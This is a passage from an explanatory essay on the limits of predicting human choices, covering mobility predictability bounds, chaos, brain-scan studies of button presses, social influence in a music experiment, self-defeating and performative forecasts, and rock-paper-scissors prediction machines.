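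where H(Π) = −Π·log₂Π − (1 − Π)·log₂(1 − Π) is the uncertainty about whether the forecast is right. The highest Π that satisfies the inequality is the limit on accuracy. With 64 places and an entropy of 0.8, it is about 93%.

Take a person called Ana, who visits only five places. Every hour she stays where she is with probability 0.9, and otherwise goes to one of the other four at random. Her entropy is

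H(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂4 = 0.47 + 0.20 = 0.67 bits.

The inequality then gives a limit of exactly 90%, which a forecaster can reach by always predicting that Ana will stay where she is. But that forecast is wrong every time she moves. A forecaster who knows she is about to leave has only a 25% chance of guessing where she will go.

The limit also depends on how often the forecaster records Ana's location. For the same movements, the limit rises to about 97% if he checks every 15 minutes and falls to about 74% if he checks every three hours. The size of a place matters too, because with places of 3 km², a trip from home to the corner shop often doesn't count as a move.

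The 93% is a limit, and Song and colleagues did not test a method that reached it. They found that a person was in the place she usually visited at that hour of the week about 70% of the time, rising to about 90% at night. Lu, Wetter and colleagues did test forecasts. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, they estimated a limit of 88% for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire. Simple models that predicted a person's next location from her recent ones were right 87% of the time for one class of travel records and 95% for another.

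Later work disputes this limit. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that neural networks exceeded the limit calculated in the usual way. No method can exceed a true limit, so the estimate must have been too low for their data. *An Information Theory Based Method for Quantifying the Predictability of Human Mobility* (2023) instead gives a tighter, lower limit and finds that information such as the weather raises predictability only slightly.

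A more basic objection is that most of these forecasts don't predict a movement. *From A to B* (2016), an analysis of GPS data from 604 people in Copenhagen, attributes limits above 90% mainly to people staying in the same place for long periods. The limit falls to roughly 70% when the task is to predict where a person goes next, regardless of when she leaves.

People's movements are hard to predict in large part because people often go somewhere new. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2018) found that 20% to 25% of moves were to places the person had not visited before in the data. A model that can only predict places the person has already visited gets all of these moves wrong, so its accuracy on moves can't exceed 75% to 80%.

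### Is routine the explanation?

These studies suggest that routine behaviour is predictable, while rare or first-time decisions are not. But some of the contrast comes from how researchers score the forecasts. If they scored births as they score locations, they might ask every month whether each Dutch resident aged 18 to 45 had a baby. Over 36 months, about 15% had a child, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right more than 99% of the time. Births would then look more predictable than locations, even though the forecaster would know nothing about who would become a parent.

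A 1998 review by Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood compared how well past behaviour and intentions predict what people do. Past behaviour was the better predictor of things people do often in the same setting, such as wearing a seat belt, while intentions better predicted things they do once or twice a year, such as getting a flu jab. A forecaster can therefore predict a person's habits from records of what they have done, but usually needs to ask what they intend to do to predict an occasional decision.

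Births are the clearest exception to the rule. Most people have only a few children, yet the Dutch models predicted births better than the American models predicted grades or job training, partly because many people had already decided to have a child and said so in the survey. Repeated choices can also be hard to predict. In the Berlin experiment, people changed their choice on 29% of the gambles when they faced them again two weeks later.

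A better explanation may be that a choice is predictable when the person has already made it and something keeps her from changing it. A job keeps people at the same workplace on most weekdays, and a couple expecting a baby will usually have one within months. Nothing similar holds a person to her earlier choice between two gambles she values about equally. This would explain why habits and planned births are both fairly predictable. It is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies compares routine and one-off decisions by the same people over the same period.

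## Does complexity set a limit that more data cannot remove?

The best Dutch model failed to identify about a third of the people who had a child, even though it used their own stated plans. Perhaps people are too complex for any amount of data to close such gaps. That could mean three different things:

- *Choice is undetermined.* A person in exactly the same state and situation, down to the last atom, could choose differently.
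- *Choice is determined but unpredictable in practice.* Only one choice can follow from the person's state and situation, but nobody can measure them well enough or calculate fast enough.
- *Choice is unpredictable in principle for any predictor inside the world.* Even ideal instruments and computers would fail, because they disturb what they measure, need time to calculate, and may influence the person.

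In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every particle, and could calculate the whole future from them. If determinism is true, this intelligence could predict every choice. But it is outside the world it predicts, so we can infer little from it about what a scientist with a scanner could do.

An undetermined choice can also be easy to predict. Suppose the decay of a radioactive atom makes a commuter take the bus instead of her car on one day in a thousand, and nothing determines when the atom decays. A forecaster who always says "car" is still right 99.9% of the time. Unexplained variation looks the same whether it has no cause or has a cause that nobody recorded, so choice experiments can't show whether choice is determined.

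### Tides and weather

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, compared the science of human nature with the study of tides. The pull of the sun and moon explains most of a tide, but the wind and the shape of the seabed also affect its height and timing, so tide tables are roughly right but rarely exact. Mill thought that human actions have causes too, but that nobody can foresee all the circumstances a person will face or know everything that has shaped her character. He attributed the complexity of social life to the number and variety of these facts, since he thought the laws were not especially numerous.

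Tide forecasters have since accounted for most local causes by fitting regular cycles to years of records from each harbour. Records of a person's earlier choices are less useful for prediction, because people often choose differently when they face the same gambles again. When two options are nearly equal in value, no cause dominates the choice as the moon dominates the tide, so minor causes decide it.

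Mill also assumed that small gaps in the data produce small errors in the forecast, which is true of tides but not of weather. He thought that anyone who knew all the circumstances could predict the weather at any future time if they could do the calculation. That may be true, but a forecast could still be badly wrong if even a few circumstances were unknown.

### Errors that double

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout. He typed in 0.506, although the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, then drifted away until the two had nothing in common. This *sensitive dependence on initial conditions* is the central feature of *chaos*. If d(0) is a small error in measuring the start, the error after time t is on average about

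d(t) = d(0)·e^(λt),

where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is positive in a chaotic system. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches D, it lasts for a time

T = ln(D / d(0)) / λ.

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement helps very little. If errors double at each step (λ = ln 2), measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by log₂(1000), or about ten steps. Another thousandfold improvement adds about ten more.

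A simple example is the rule "double the number and drop any whole-number part", so that 0.6 becomes 1.2 and then 0.2. The table shows the rule applied to a true starting value of 0.3 and to two slightly wrong measurements of it.

| Step | True value | Forecast from 0.301 | Forecast from 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.301 | 0.300001 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.816 | 0.800016 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.800256 |
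| 18 | 0.2 | 0.344 | 0.462144 |

The cruder forecast is useless by step 8, and the one that is a thousand times more precise is useless by step 18.

Chaos makes averages much less difficult to predict than single values. From almost any starting value, the numbers this rule produces spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who can't tell whether the hundredth number will be above 0.5 can still predict that about half of all the numbers will be. Choice rates are likewise easier to predict than single choices, but this doesn't show that chaos is the cause, because random noise has the same effect.

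### Does choice behave like the weather?

To show that choice is chaotic, researchers would have to put a person into almost the same state twice and watch the difference grow exponentially. Nobody can do this, so the case for chaos rests on an analogy with the weather and on indirect evidence from brain cells.

In 2010, Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra electrical pulse in a single cell of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra pulses in the cells it connects to. Small disturbances in the brain can therefore grow quickly. But the researchers concluded that the brain must rely on signals that survive them, such as the average rate at which cells fire. If they are right, the details of brain activity could be chaotic without changing most choices.

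The exponent λ can also be negative, in which case errors shrink and rough information is enough for a good forecast. For example, a person with a train to catch will probably be on the platform at eight o'clock whether she woke up cheerful or gloomy.

When options are nearly tied, a tiny difference can also decide the choice, but it matters only once and doesn't have to double repeatedly. A precise enough measurement just before the choice could make it predictable.

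Chaos would limit prediction in principle if it amplified quantum events enough to change people's choices. Quantum physics limits how small d(0) can be, so T would have a maximum that no instrument could extend. Nobody has shown that this amplification happens in ordinary human decisions, or how long the maximum would be.

### Calculations without a shortcut

A process can be hard to predict even if the forecaster knows its starting state exactly. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no faster way to find its result than to work through every step.

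His best-known candidate, Rule 30, starts with a single black cell in a row of white ones. Each later row follows from the one above it. If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour was black. If its left neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only if it and its right neighbour were both white. The middle column looks random, and nobody has found a quick way to calculate its millionth cell or proved that none exists.

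If human deliberation were irreducible, no simple formula could replace it, and a predictor would have to reproduce it step by step. A computer could still predict the choice by running those steps faster than the brain does. Predicting whether someone will accept a gamble may not require every step, because the answer describes the brain's activity only very coarsely. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some irreducible systems follow simple rules when described more coarsely.

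### Predicting a button press

Brain scans offer a more direct test of what extra data can do. For *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A new letter appeared on a screen every half-second, and people reported which letter they saw when they decided. A scanner tracked blood flow in the brain, which indicates where cells are active. The researchers trained a program to tell left presses from right ones by the pattern of activity.

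Two regions, one at the front of the brain and one further back, contained information about the choice before people reported making it. In the front region, this information appeared seven seconds ahead, or perhaps ten, because blood flow lags behind brain activity. *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?* (Lages and Jaworska, 2012) gives the accuracy as 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A forecaster who gives every predicted press a probability of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, only 4% lower than the 0.25 for one who always says 0.5.

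Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the finding in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, using a stronger scanner and analysing 11 people. They predicted up to 57% of presses from the front of the brain, though in the opposite hemisphere from the original study.

Lages and Jaworska showed that a scanner may not be necessary for this level of accuracy. People are bad at producing random sequences, so each press contains some information about the next. They repeated the task without a scanner and predicted each press from the one before. Among 12 people who met the original study's requirement for a fairly even split between left and right, the predictions were correct 61.6% of the time. Among 19 people, including those who didn't meet the requirement, they were correct 55.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

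*Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the brain signal was just a trace of the previous press by using it to identify that press instead of the next one. A trace should have identified the previous press better, but the signal didn't identify it at all. The signal therefore seems to be about the coming choice. However, in the same data, the previous press predicted the next one 62% to 64% of the time, slightly better than the scans did. The test doesn't show whether a forecaster who already knew the previous press would gain anything from the scan.

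The same reply gives the uncertainty of each press as about 0.95 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. Fano's inequality, which the studies of phone users applied to locations, implies that forecasts based on earlier presses can be right at most about 63% of the time. Such forecasts had therefore nearly reached their limit. Nobody knows the limit for forecasts based on brain activity, because each point in the original scans averaged the activity of a huge number of cells over several seconds.

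Finer measurements give better predictions over shorter periods. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded individual brain cells in patients with epilepsy. From these recordings, they could predict with more than 80% accuracy that a decision to move was coming, about 0.7 seconds before the patients reported making it. In a conference abstract, Jeay Bizot (2023) reports less success in predicting what people would do. When people decided at the last moment, a program could not predict their choice from electrical brain activity until very close to the movement.

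### A random build-up

Long before the scanner studies, researchers knew that electrical activity over the middle of the scalp builds up for a second or more before a spontaneous movement. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet found that this buildup, called the *readiness potential*, began at least 0.3 seconds before people reported an urge to move. Many took this as evidence that the brain makes a decision before the person is aware of it.

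Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that much of the build-up is random. Their model resembles the drift–diffusion model, but with a leak:

change in x = (I − k·x)·Δt + random jolt.

Here x is the level of activity, I is a weak push from the instruction to move at some point, and k is the strength of the leak, which pulls x back down. The push alone leaves x just below a threshold, and the person moves when a random rise takes x over it.

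A smooth build-up then appears because researchers average the recordings from just before each movement. The same would happen in a choppy harbour where a wave occasionally splashes over the wall. If we lined up the water levels from the few seconds before each splash and averaged them, the average would rise steadily, even though no process in the harbour was building up to a splash.

Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and the same settings reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. If activity is always drifting up and down, people should also react faster to an unexpected click when that activity is near the threshold. To test this new prediction, the researchers interrupted people with clicks at random times, and the fastest reactions followed a build-up that had started before the click. The build-up could not have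 been preparation for the click, because people weren't expecting one.

This model explains when people move but not which button they press, so it doesn't directly explain the scanner results. Bode and colleagues suggest that a similar slow drift may lead to the choice between left and right. In either case, the model treats the fluctuations as random, but they could still have causes.

The model also implies a limit different from the one chaos sets. If the leak removes half of any fluctuation every 1.4 seconds, only about 3% of it is left after seven seconds, and new jolts have replaced the rest. Measuring current activity more precisely would hardly help predict a movement seven seconds away, because most of the jolts that decide the movement haven't happened yet.

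Later work has not settled the matter. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, told people to cancel their movement if they heard a tone, then asked whether they had been preparing to move. The early build-up was unrelated to their answers. It appeared before tones that came too late for people to stop, which may explain why earlier studies linked it to awareness. Computer modelling favoured the random build-up. But as Gavenas and colleagues note, critics have shown that a steady rise, at a speed that varies from trial to trial, can also explain the waiting times and the shape of the signal. The difference matters for prediction because a forecaster who could measure the speed of a steady rise early on could work out when it would reach the threshold. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*,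 link the signal to what people expect their movement to produce, which suggests it is not only noise.

It is also unclear how much pressing a button for no reason can teach us about other choices. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between charities. The usual readiness potential appeared when the choice made no difference to the donations, but was largely absent when the choice determined which charity would receive $1,000.

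### The same songs in eight worlds

Complexity also arises between people, and the evidence for this is much more direct. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them.

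Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so differences between them had to come from chance and from how people reacted to each other.

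Downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than among participants who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by the independent group's downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th among independent listeners but came first in one world and 40th in another.

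A simple model shows how copying can have this effect. Suppose two equally good songs each start with one download, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. The chance that the first two listeners both pick song A is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance that both pick B is also one third, which leaves one third for a split. The pattern continues, so after 1,000 listeners, the number who picked A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. If the listeners chose independently, A's share would nearly always be between 47% and 53%.

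Mill thought that claims that are only probable about individuals become certain about large groups. This holds when people choose independently, because their differences cancel out. When they copy each other, the effects of early chance choices spread, and adding more people doesn't remove them.

Salganik and colleagues concluded that no amount of information about the songs or the participants could remove this unpredictability. That is right for the information record companies have before a release, but too strong if the information includes who arrives when and how each person will react. After the release, the companies' predictions can quickly improve. In the two-song model, if A has 70 of the first 100 new downloads, its final share will probably be within five percentage points of 70%.

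Copying can even make single choices easier to predict. Once A has 70% of downloads, guessing that the next listener will pick A is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% if listeners ignore the counts. The experiment measured songs' success and did not test predictions of single choices, so it is strong evidence that social influence amplifies chance in groups, but not that individuals are chaotic.

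### What would a perfect brain scan change?

If a scanner could record the complete state of a person's brain at one moment without changing it, and a computer could work out what the brain would do before it did it, this would solve Mill's problem of knowing a person's character, but not his other problem, that nobody can foresee her circumstances.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued from the 1950s onwards that sciences of complex systems can predict patterns but usually not particular events. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he compared this to watching a ball game between players of similar skill. A scientist who knew the state of every player's attention, muscles and mind at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can know all that, but anyone who knows the rules can predict the kinds of moves players will make. The music experiment fits his view, since Salganik and colleagues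 could expect a few big hits but could not predict which songs they would be.

The main reply to Hayek is that better data can make it possible to predict individual events where only general patterns could be predicted before. Weather forecasters now predict particular storms that their predecessors could describe only as typical of the season. A perfect brain scan would supply many of the facts Hayek thought were out of reach. In his 1952 book *The Sensory Order*, Hayek also argued that a system can fully explain only systems simpler than itself, so no brain can fully explain a brain. Even if that is true, it doesn't rule out prediction by a larger machine, and predicting one choice doesn't require fully explaining the brain.

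Donald Davidson, the philosopher who had tried to measure music students' preferences with gambles, published a more abstract argument in *Mental Events* (1970). It starts from three principles:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, as when a decision moves an arm.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law, with no exceptions, covers the two.
3. No strict laws connect mental events, described as mental, with physical events.

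Davidson defended the third principle by considering how we work out what people think. We can't identify one belief or desire alone, because we interpret each in light of the others and try to make sense of the person as reasonably rational overall. For example, if somebody seems to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, we may decide that we misunderstood what A meant to her. Physics has no such standard of rationality, so Davidson argued that its categories can't correspond exactly to those of psychology. He concluded that every mental event that interacts with the physical world is a physical event, and that strict laws apply to it only when it is described in physical terms.

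If this argument works, it applies even with a perfect scan, but it sets no limit on the prediction of movements. The computer could predict from physical laws alone that a hand will press the left button, though somebody would still have to interpret the press as a donation or a mistake. Forecasters also don't need strict laws. A link between a brain pattern and a preference is extremely useful even if it holds only 99% of the time.

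In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described four sources of unpredictability in human life. He accepted that much else is predictable, thanks to timetables, routines and statistical regularities. He was arguing against the claim that social scientists and managers know laws of human behavior that let them control people. The table shows how a perfect scan of one person would affect each source.

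| Source | Why it prevents prediction | With a perfect scan |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas | Nobody can predict the invention of the wheel in detail without already having the idea of a wheel | The computer could have the idea before the person does, but it would then be the inventor |
| Decisions not yet made | A person who is still deciding can't know what she will decide | An observer could know, if he stayed out of her way |
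| Strategy | People try to guess and mislead each other | The observer would need scans of all the players |
| Accidents | Trivial events can have large effects, such as Napoleon's cold at Waterloo | The scan would include the effects of a cold she already has, but not of one she catches tomorrow |

The main reply to MacIntyre is that most choices don't involve new ideas or opponents. For example, a person choosing between a coin toss and a sure amount of money in a laboratory isn't inventing anything or trying to outwit anybody. Prediction is harder when the observer interacts with the person, because the person may react to the forecast.

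Accidents are the most general of the four, and they limit what a perfect scan of a person could predict even if determinism is true. A scan taken a second before a choice could miss very little, since few outside events have time to affect it, but one taken a year before would leave out the phone calls, illnesses and conversations that reach the person in the meantime. To predict those, the forecaster would have to scan everyone the person might meet, and then everyone those people might meet.

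## Can people defeat a prediction of their own choice?

A person who hears a forecast of her own choice may choose differently because of it, whereas a published tide table has no effect on the tide. In the 1960s, some philosophers concluded that certain choices can't be predicted, however much the forecaster knows. Economists and computer scientists have since studied when a forecast can stay accurate even though people react to it.

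### Doing the opposite

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay imagines an observer who knows every detail of your brain and tells you whether you will have porridge or prunes for breakfast. Hearing the prediction changes your brain, so it is no longer in the state on which the observer based the prediction. If he adjusts the prediction to allow for the effect of telling you, he must also allow for the effect of that adjustment, and so on without end.

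Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a forecaster can fail even if he announces nothing. Suppose a woman would rather refuse the coin toss than accept it, and that the difference is worth $3 to her. Proving the forecaster wrong is worth $5. Scriven calls such a person *contrapredictive*, because she cares more about defeating the forecast than about which option she gets. Suppose she also knows everything the forecaster knows about her, and has time to work out what follows from it. The argument then goes like this:

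1. Assume that the forecaster's information implies that she will refuse.
2. She has the same information, so she can work out that he expects her to refuse.
3. She would rather defeat the forecast, so she accepts.
4. The information therefore implied something false, or it never implied a definite choice.

In Scriven's view, somebody could explain her choice exactly afterwards, even though nobody with the same information could have predicted it. He didn't conclude that the choice has no cause.

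One objection is that if a forecaster knew everything about a person, she would have to do what he predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. Somebody guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing forecaster would have predicted. If he defeats ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched the forecaster's prediction is less than one in a thousand, so he has almost certainly defeated at least one prediction that the forecaster would have made.

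### Who finishes first?

A year later, Lewis and Richardson objected in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the argument relies on a hidden premise that both the predictor and the chooser can finish their calculations. Each has to work through what the other is doing. Suppose this takes each of them at least one more step than the other can make. If the predictor can make 1,000 steps and the chooser can make 900, only the predictor finishes, so the chooser never learns the forecast and the predictor is right. If the chooser can make 1,100, the predictor doesn't finish and has to guess. No pair of numbers lets both finish.

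Scriven wanted to prove that there could be a person whom no forecaster could predict. Lewis and Richardson deny this, though they accept that for any given forecaster there could be someone whom that forecaster can't predict. A person whom no forecaster could predict would need unlimited capacity to calculate, and if the forecaster had it too, neither would ever finish calculating.

This objection applies only when a person has to calculate the forecast herself. It doesn't help a forecaster who announces his answer, because hearing an answer takes almost no calculation. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a simple device that defeats any announced forecast. It has a red light and a green light, and it turns on whichever one the forecaster did not name. Nobody would credit the device with free will, so a person's ability to do the same is not evidence that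 she has it.

This *paradox of predictability* may seem to conflict with determinism, since a fully determined device should be predictable. Dorst credits a 2010 paper by Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers with emphasising that the forecast is a physical event. An observer outside the universe could predict both the announcement and the light, because the device could not react to his forecast. A bystander inside the universe who hears "red" and silently expects green will also be right, as long as the device doesn't respond to his expectation.

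Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the paradox stems from undecidability, meaning that no calculation can settle the question. He compared it with Alan Turing's proof that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, somebody could write another that ran it and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

Rummens (2022) replied in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that in some clear examples everything is decidable. For instance, a forecaster who knows that he will say "red" can correctly conclude that the light will be green. He has the right answer in his memory but can't reveal it without making it wrong. This seems right for the device, where the difficulty is announcing the answer rather than finding it.

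Dorst asks for a deeper explanation of why a perfect forecaster can't meet a device built to defy forecasts. Imprecise measurement doesn't fully explain this, because the device could work reliably despite small errors. Dorst argues that laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens, including the future, so a forecaster who will later meet the device can't yet know them. The limit on announced forecasts holds whether or not this view of laws is true.

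### Forecasts kept secret

MacKay accepted that if the brain is a deterministic system, an observer who knew every outside influence on it could forecast the choice accurately, provided the observer kept quiet about the forecast. So the argument shows only that some forecasts stop being accurate if the people they describe hear them, not that people's choices are unpredictable.

Keeping a forecast secret is difficult if the forecaster wants to use it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a driver because of his terrible record. The driver learns from the refusal that the insurer expects another accident, and he may then drive more carefully. Scriven advises anyone with a secret source of good forecasts to save it for an occasion when the gain is large, since using it may give it away. Rummens also notes that acting on a secret forecast can reveal it to the person it is about.

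Most people also don't want to defeat a forecast. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, gives the example of his own hotel breakfasts. Somebody who looked inside his brain would predict a full English breakfast without beans. If they told him so, he would believe them and still not order beans. This is a problem for MacKay, who held, in a 1960 article and elsewhere, that before a person decides, no forecast of her choice exists that she would be right to accept as inevitable. MacKay could reply that if Coghill had rejected the forecast and ordered beans, the forecast would have been false. But the forecaster is right if Coghill leaves out the beans, and doesn't need to show that he had no alternative.

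### Public forecasts that come true

Two 1954 articles showed that a public forecast about a group can be correct even if people react to it. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may lead some voters to back the expected winner and others the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered forecasts of prices and other economic events.

Suppose that if a pollster announces that a share x of voters will support a proposal, the share who actually support it is

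f(x) = 0.6 − 0.2x.

Announcing 60% leads to 48%, and announcing 30% leads to 54%, so both forecasts are wrong. An accurate forecast x must satisfy x = 0.6 − 0.2x, so x = 0.5. If the pollster announces 50%, 50% support the proposal. MacKay's endless series of allowances converges in this example. A pollster who starts with 60% and keeps allowing for the reaction gets 48%, then 50.4%, then 49.92%, getting closer to 50% each time.

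The result doesn't depend on this formula. The actual share is always between 0 and 1, so it is at least as large as an announcement of 0 and no larger than an announcement of 1. If the actual share changes without jumps as the announcement rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal for at least one announcement. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*.

A contrary person can defeat any yes-or-no forecast she hears by doing the opposite. Scriven thought that she could defeat forecasts of probabilities just as easily, by choosing an option (100 − r)% of the time when the forecast is r%. But this rule makes a forecast of 50% come true. To defeat every forecast, her probability of choosing the option has to jump at some point as the forecast rises. For example, she could always choose the option when the forecast is 50% or less, and never choose it otherwise.

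A group's behavior can also jump in response to a small change in a prediction. Scriven points out that the predicted winner of an election changes when the forecast crosses 50%. Suppose 52% of voters would support a candidate, but 5% of all voters would desert her if she were forecast to win. Any forecast above 50% then leads to 47%, and any other forecast leads to 52%, so no public forecast is correct. If only 1% would desert her, a forecast of 51% would be correct. Whether Simon's result applies to a real election therefore depends on how voters react to a predicted winner, which we can't learn from the mathematics.

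There can also be several fixed points. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because people expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Either "hardly anyone will withdraw" or "nearly everyone will withdraw" could come true if depositors believed it. A forecaster whom everybody trusts would then choose the outcome by choosing which prediction to publish.

### Performative prediction

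Lenders, search engines and hospitals make forecasts continually and retrain their models on what happens next. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of this in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. Let θ stand for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the pattern of data that appears once people are reacting to that model. A setting θ* is *performatively stable* if

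θ* minimises the expected error of θ on data from D(θ*).

A company that deploys a stable model and then retrains it on the resulting data gets the same model back. In the proposal example, 50% is a stable forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if people react weakly enough to the predictions and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. For squared error and a single forecast share, this happens if the actual share always moves by at most a fixed fraction, below one, of the change in the forecast. In the example the fraction is one fifth, so each forecast is one fifth as far from 50% as the last. If the share instead moved in the opposite direction by one and a half times the change in the forecast, a first announcement of 52% would lead to 47%, then 54.5%, then 43.25%, each further from the fixed point of 50%.

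A stable model isn't always the most accurate one. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error after its own effects are included, so it minimises the expected error of θ on data from D(θ). Suppose employees tend to copy each other, so if their employer announces that a share x will join a pension scheme, a share 0.3 + 0.6x joins. The table shows the expected squared error when the employer uses the announced share as the forecast for each person.

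| Announced share | Share who join | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the announcement of 75% is true, but announcing 100% gives the lowest squared error because it makes the employees' choices more alike. Under squared error, honest forecasts score best only if they don't affect the outcome. Otherwise, a forecaster can improve his score by pushing people towards the same choice.

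In 2024 Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt measured how strong such effects are by using a browser extension to rearrange search results at random and analysing tens of thousands of clicks. People clicked on a result less often when it was moved down the page. A search engine that predicts which link somebody wants and puts it first therefore makes its own prediction more likely to come true.

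The effect can also be small. In 2023 Perdomo and colleagues studied a system that predicts which pupils in Wisconsin are at risk of not graduating. It ranked pupils by risk fairly accurately, but there was little evidence that its warnings led more of them to graduate.

A model can look accurate after deployment even when using it causes harm. In 2025 Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed how this can happen in medicine. If doctors stop treating patients who a model predicts will do badly, those patients may do badly because they went untreated, and their outcomes will then match the prediction.

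In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related point about government policy, now called the *Lucas critique*. A model fitted to past behaviour may fail when the government changes its policy, because people adjust their expectations. For example, past data may show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. If a government raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms will come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, so unemployment may not fall. Lucas wanted economists to model the tastes and technology behind people's decisions, which he expected to stay the same when policy changes. This helps only if tastes are stable, and the experiments in which the same person's caution varied from task to task are a reason to doubt that they are.

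### Unpredictability as a strategy

Scriven also considered people who can't work out what a forecaster expects. Their best defence is to choose at random. With two options, this defeats the forecast half the time, whereas working out the forecast would defeat it every time. Random choice works better when there are more options. With five, the forecaster will be right only 20% of the time.

The standard example is *matching pennies*. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If a player shows heads with probability p, an opponent who knows this can win with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Only p = 0.5 limits the opponent to winning half the rounds. Each choice must also be independent of the earlier ones, which rules out regular patterns such as strict alternation.

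People find it hard to be unpredictable, and usually switch between options too often. The patterns are faint, as in the imitation coin flips, but even a small advantage can help an opponent over a long game.

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built a machine that played matching pennies against visitors and colleagues. It looked for patterns in what players did after winning or losing, and guessed at random when it found none. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. The advantage was small, but luck would almost never produce it over so many rounds.

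His colleague Claude Shannon built a simpler version. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had switched sides between them. For each situation, it recorded whether the player had switched or stayed the last two times. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. When the two machines played each other, Shannon's won about 55% of rounds.

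A player who knew Shannon's rule and kept track of the machine's memory could beat it. Whenever the machine was about to make a prediction, she would do the opposite and win. The machine would then have two different actions in memory for that situation, so it would guess the next time, and she would win half of those rounds. She would repeat her latest action while it guessed, which would set up another false prediction. Overall, she would win 75% of rounds. This is Scriven's strategy in practice, and it works because she has all the machine's information and can finish the calculation in time.

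Modern programs have a larger advantage. In 2020, Lei Wang and colleagues described a rock-paper-scissors program that combined several simple models, each using a different number of past rounds, and switched to whichever had recently done best. It played 300 rounds against each of 52 people and beat more than 95% of them. This doesn't mean it predicted 95% of their moves, because a small advantage in each round is enough to win most long matches.

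People can learn to be less predictable. In 1986 Allen Neuringer gave people feedback on how their sequences of key presses differed from random ones, and with practice their sequences passed his statistical tests. Experience and high stakes may also help. A 2003 paper by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta analysed 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football and found that kickers did about equally well on either side, and that their earlier kicks didn't help to predict the next one. In a 2001 study by Mark Walker and John Wooders, top tennis players' serves were also about equally successful to either side, but the players changed direction more often than they would have at random.

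### When the forecaster makes the choice

Prediction can also make people's behaviour more predictable. An AI agent that shops or picks films for somebody has to estimate what she would want. If it acts on that estimate, she has no chance to choose differently.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (Matz, Horton and Goethals, 2025) compared 110,000 real choices by 1,000 American social media users with the choices AI agents would make on their behalf, according to Columbia Business School. The agents' choices were more conventional than people's own. They differed less from person to person and were less varied for each person.

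Giving the agent information about the person kept people more distinct from one another but narrowed the range of each person's own choices. The size of these effects depended on the agent's design, so some of the loss of variety may be avoidable.

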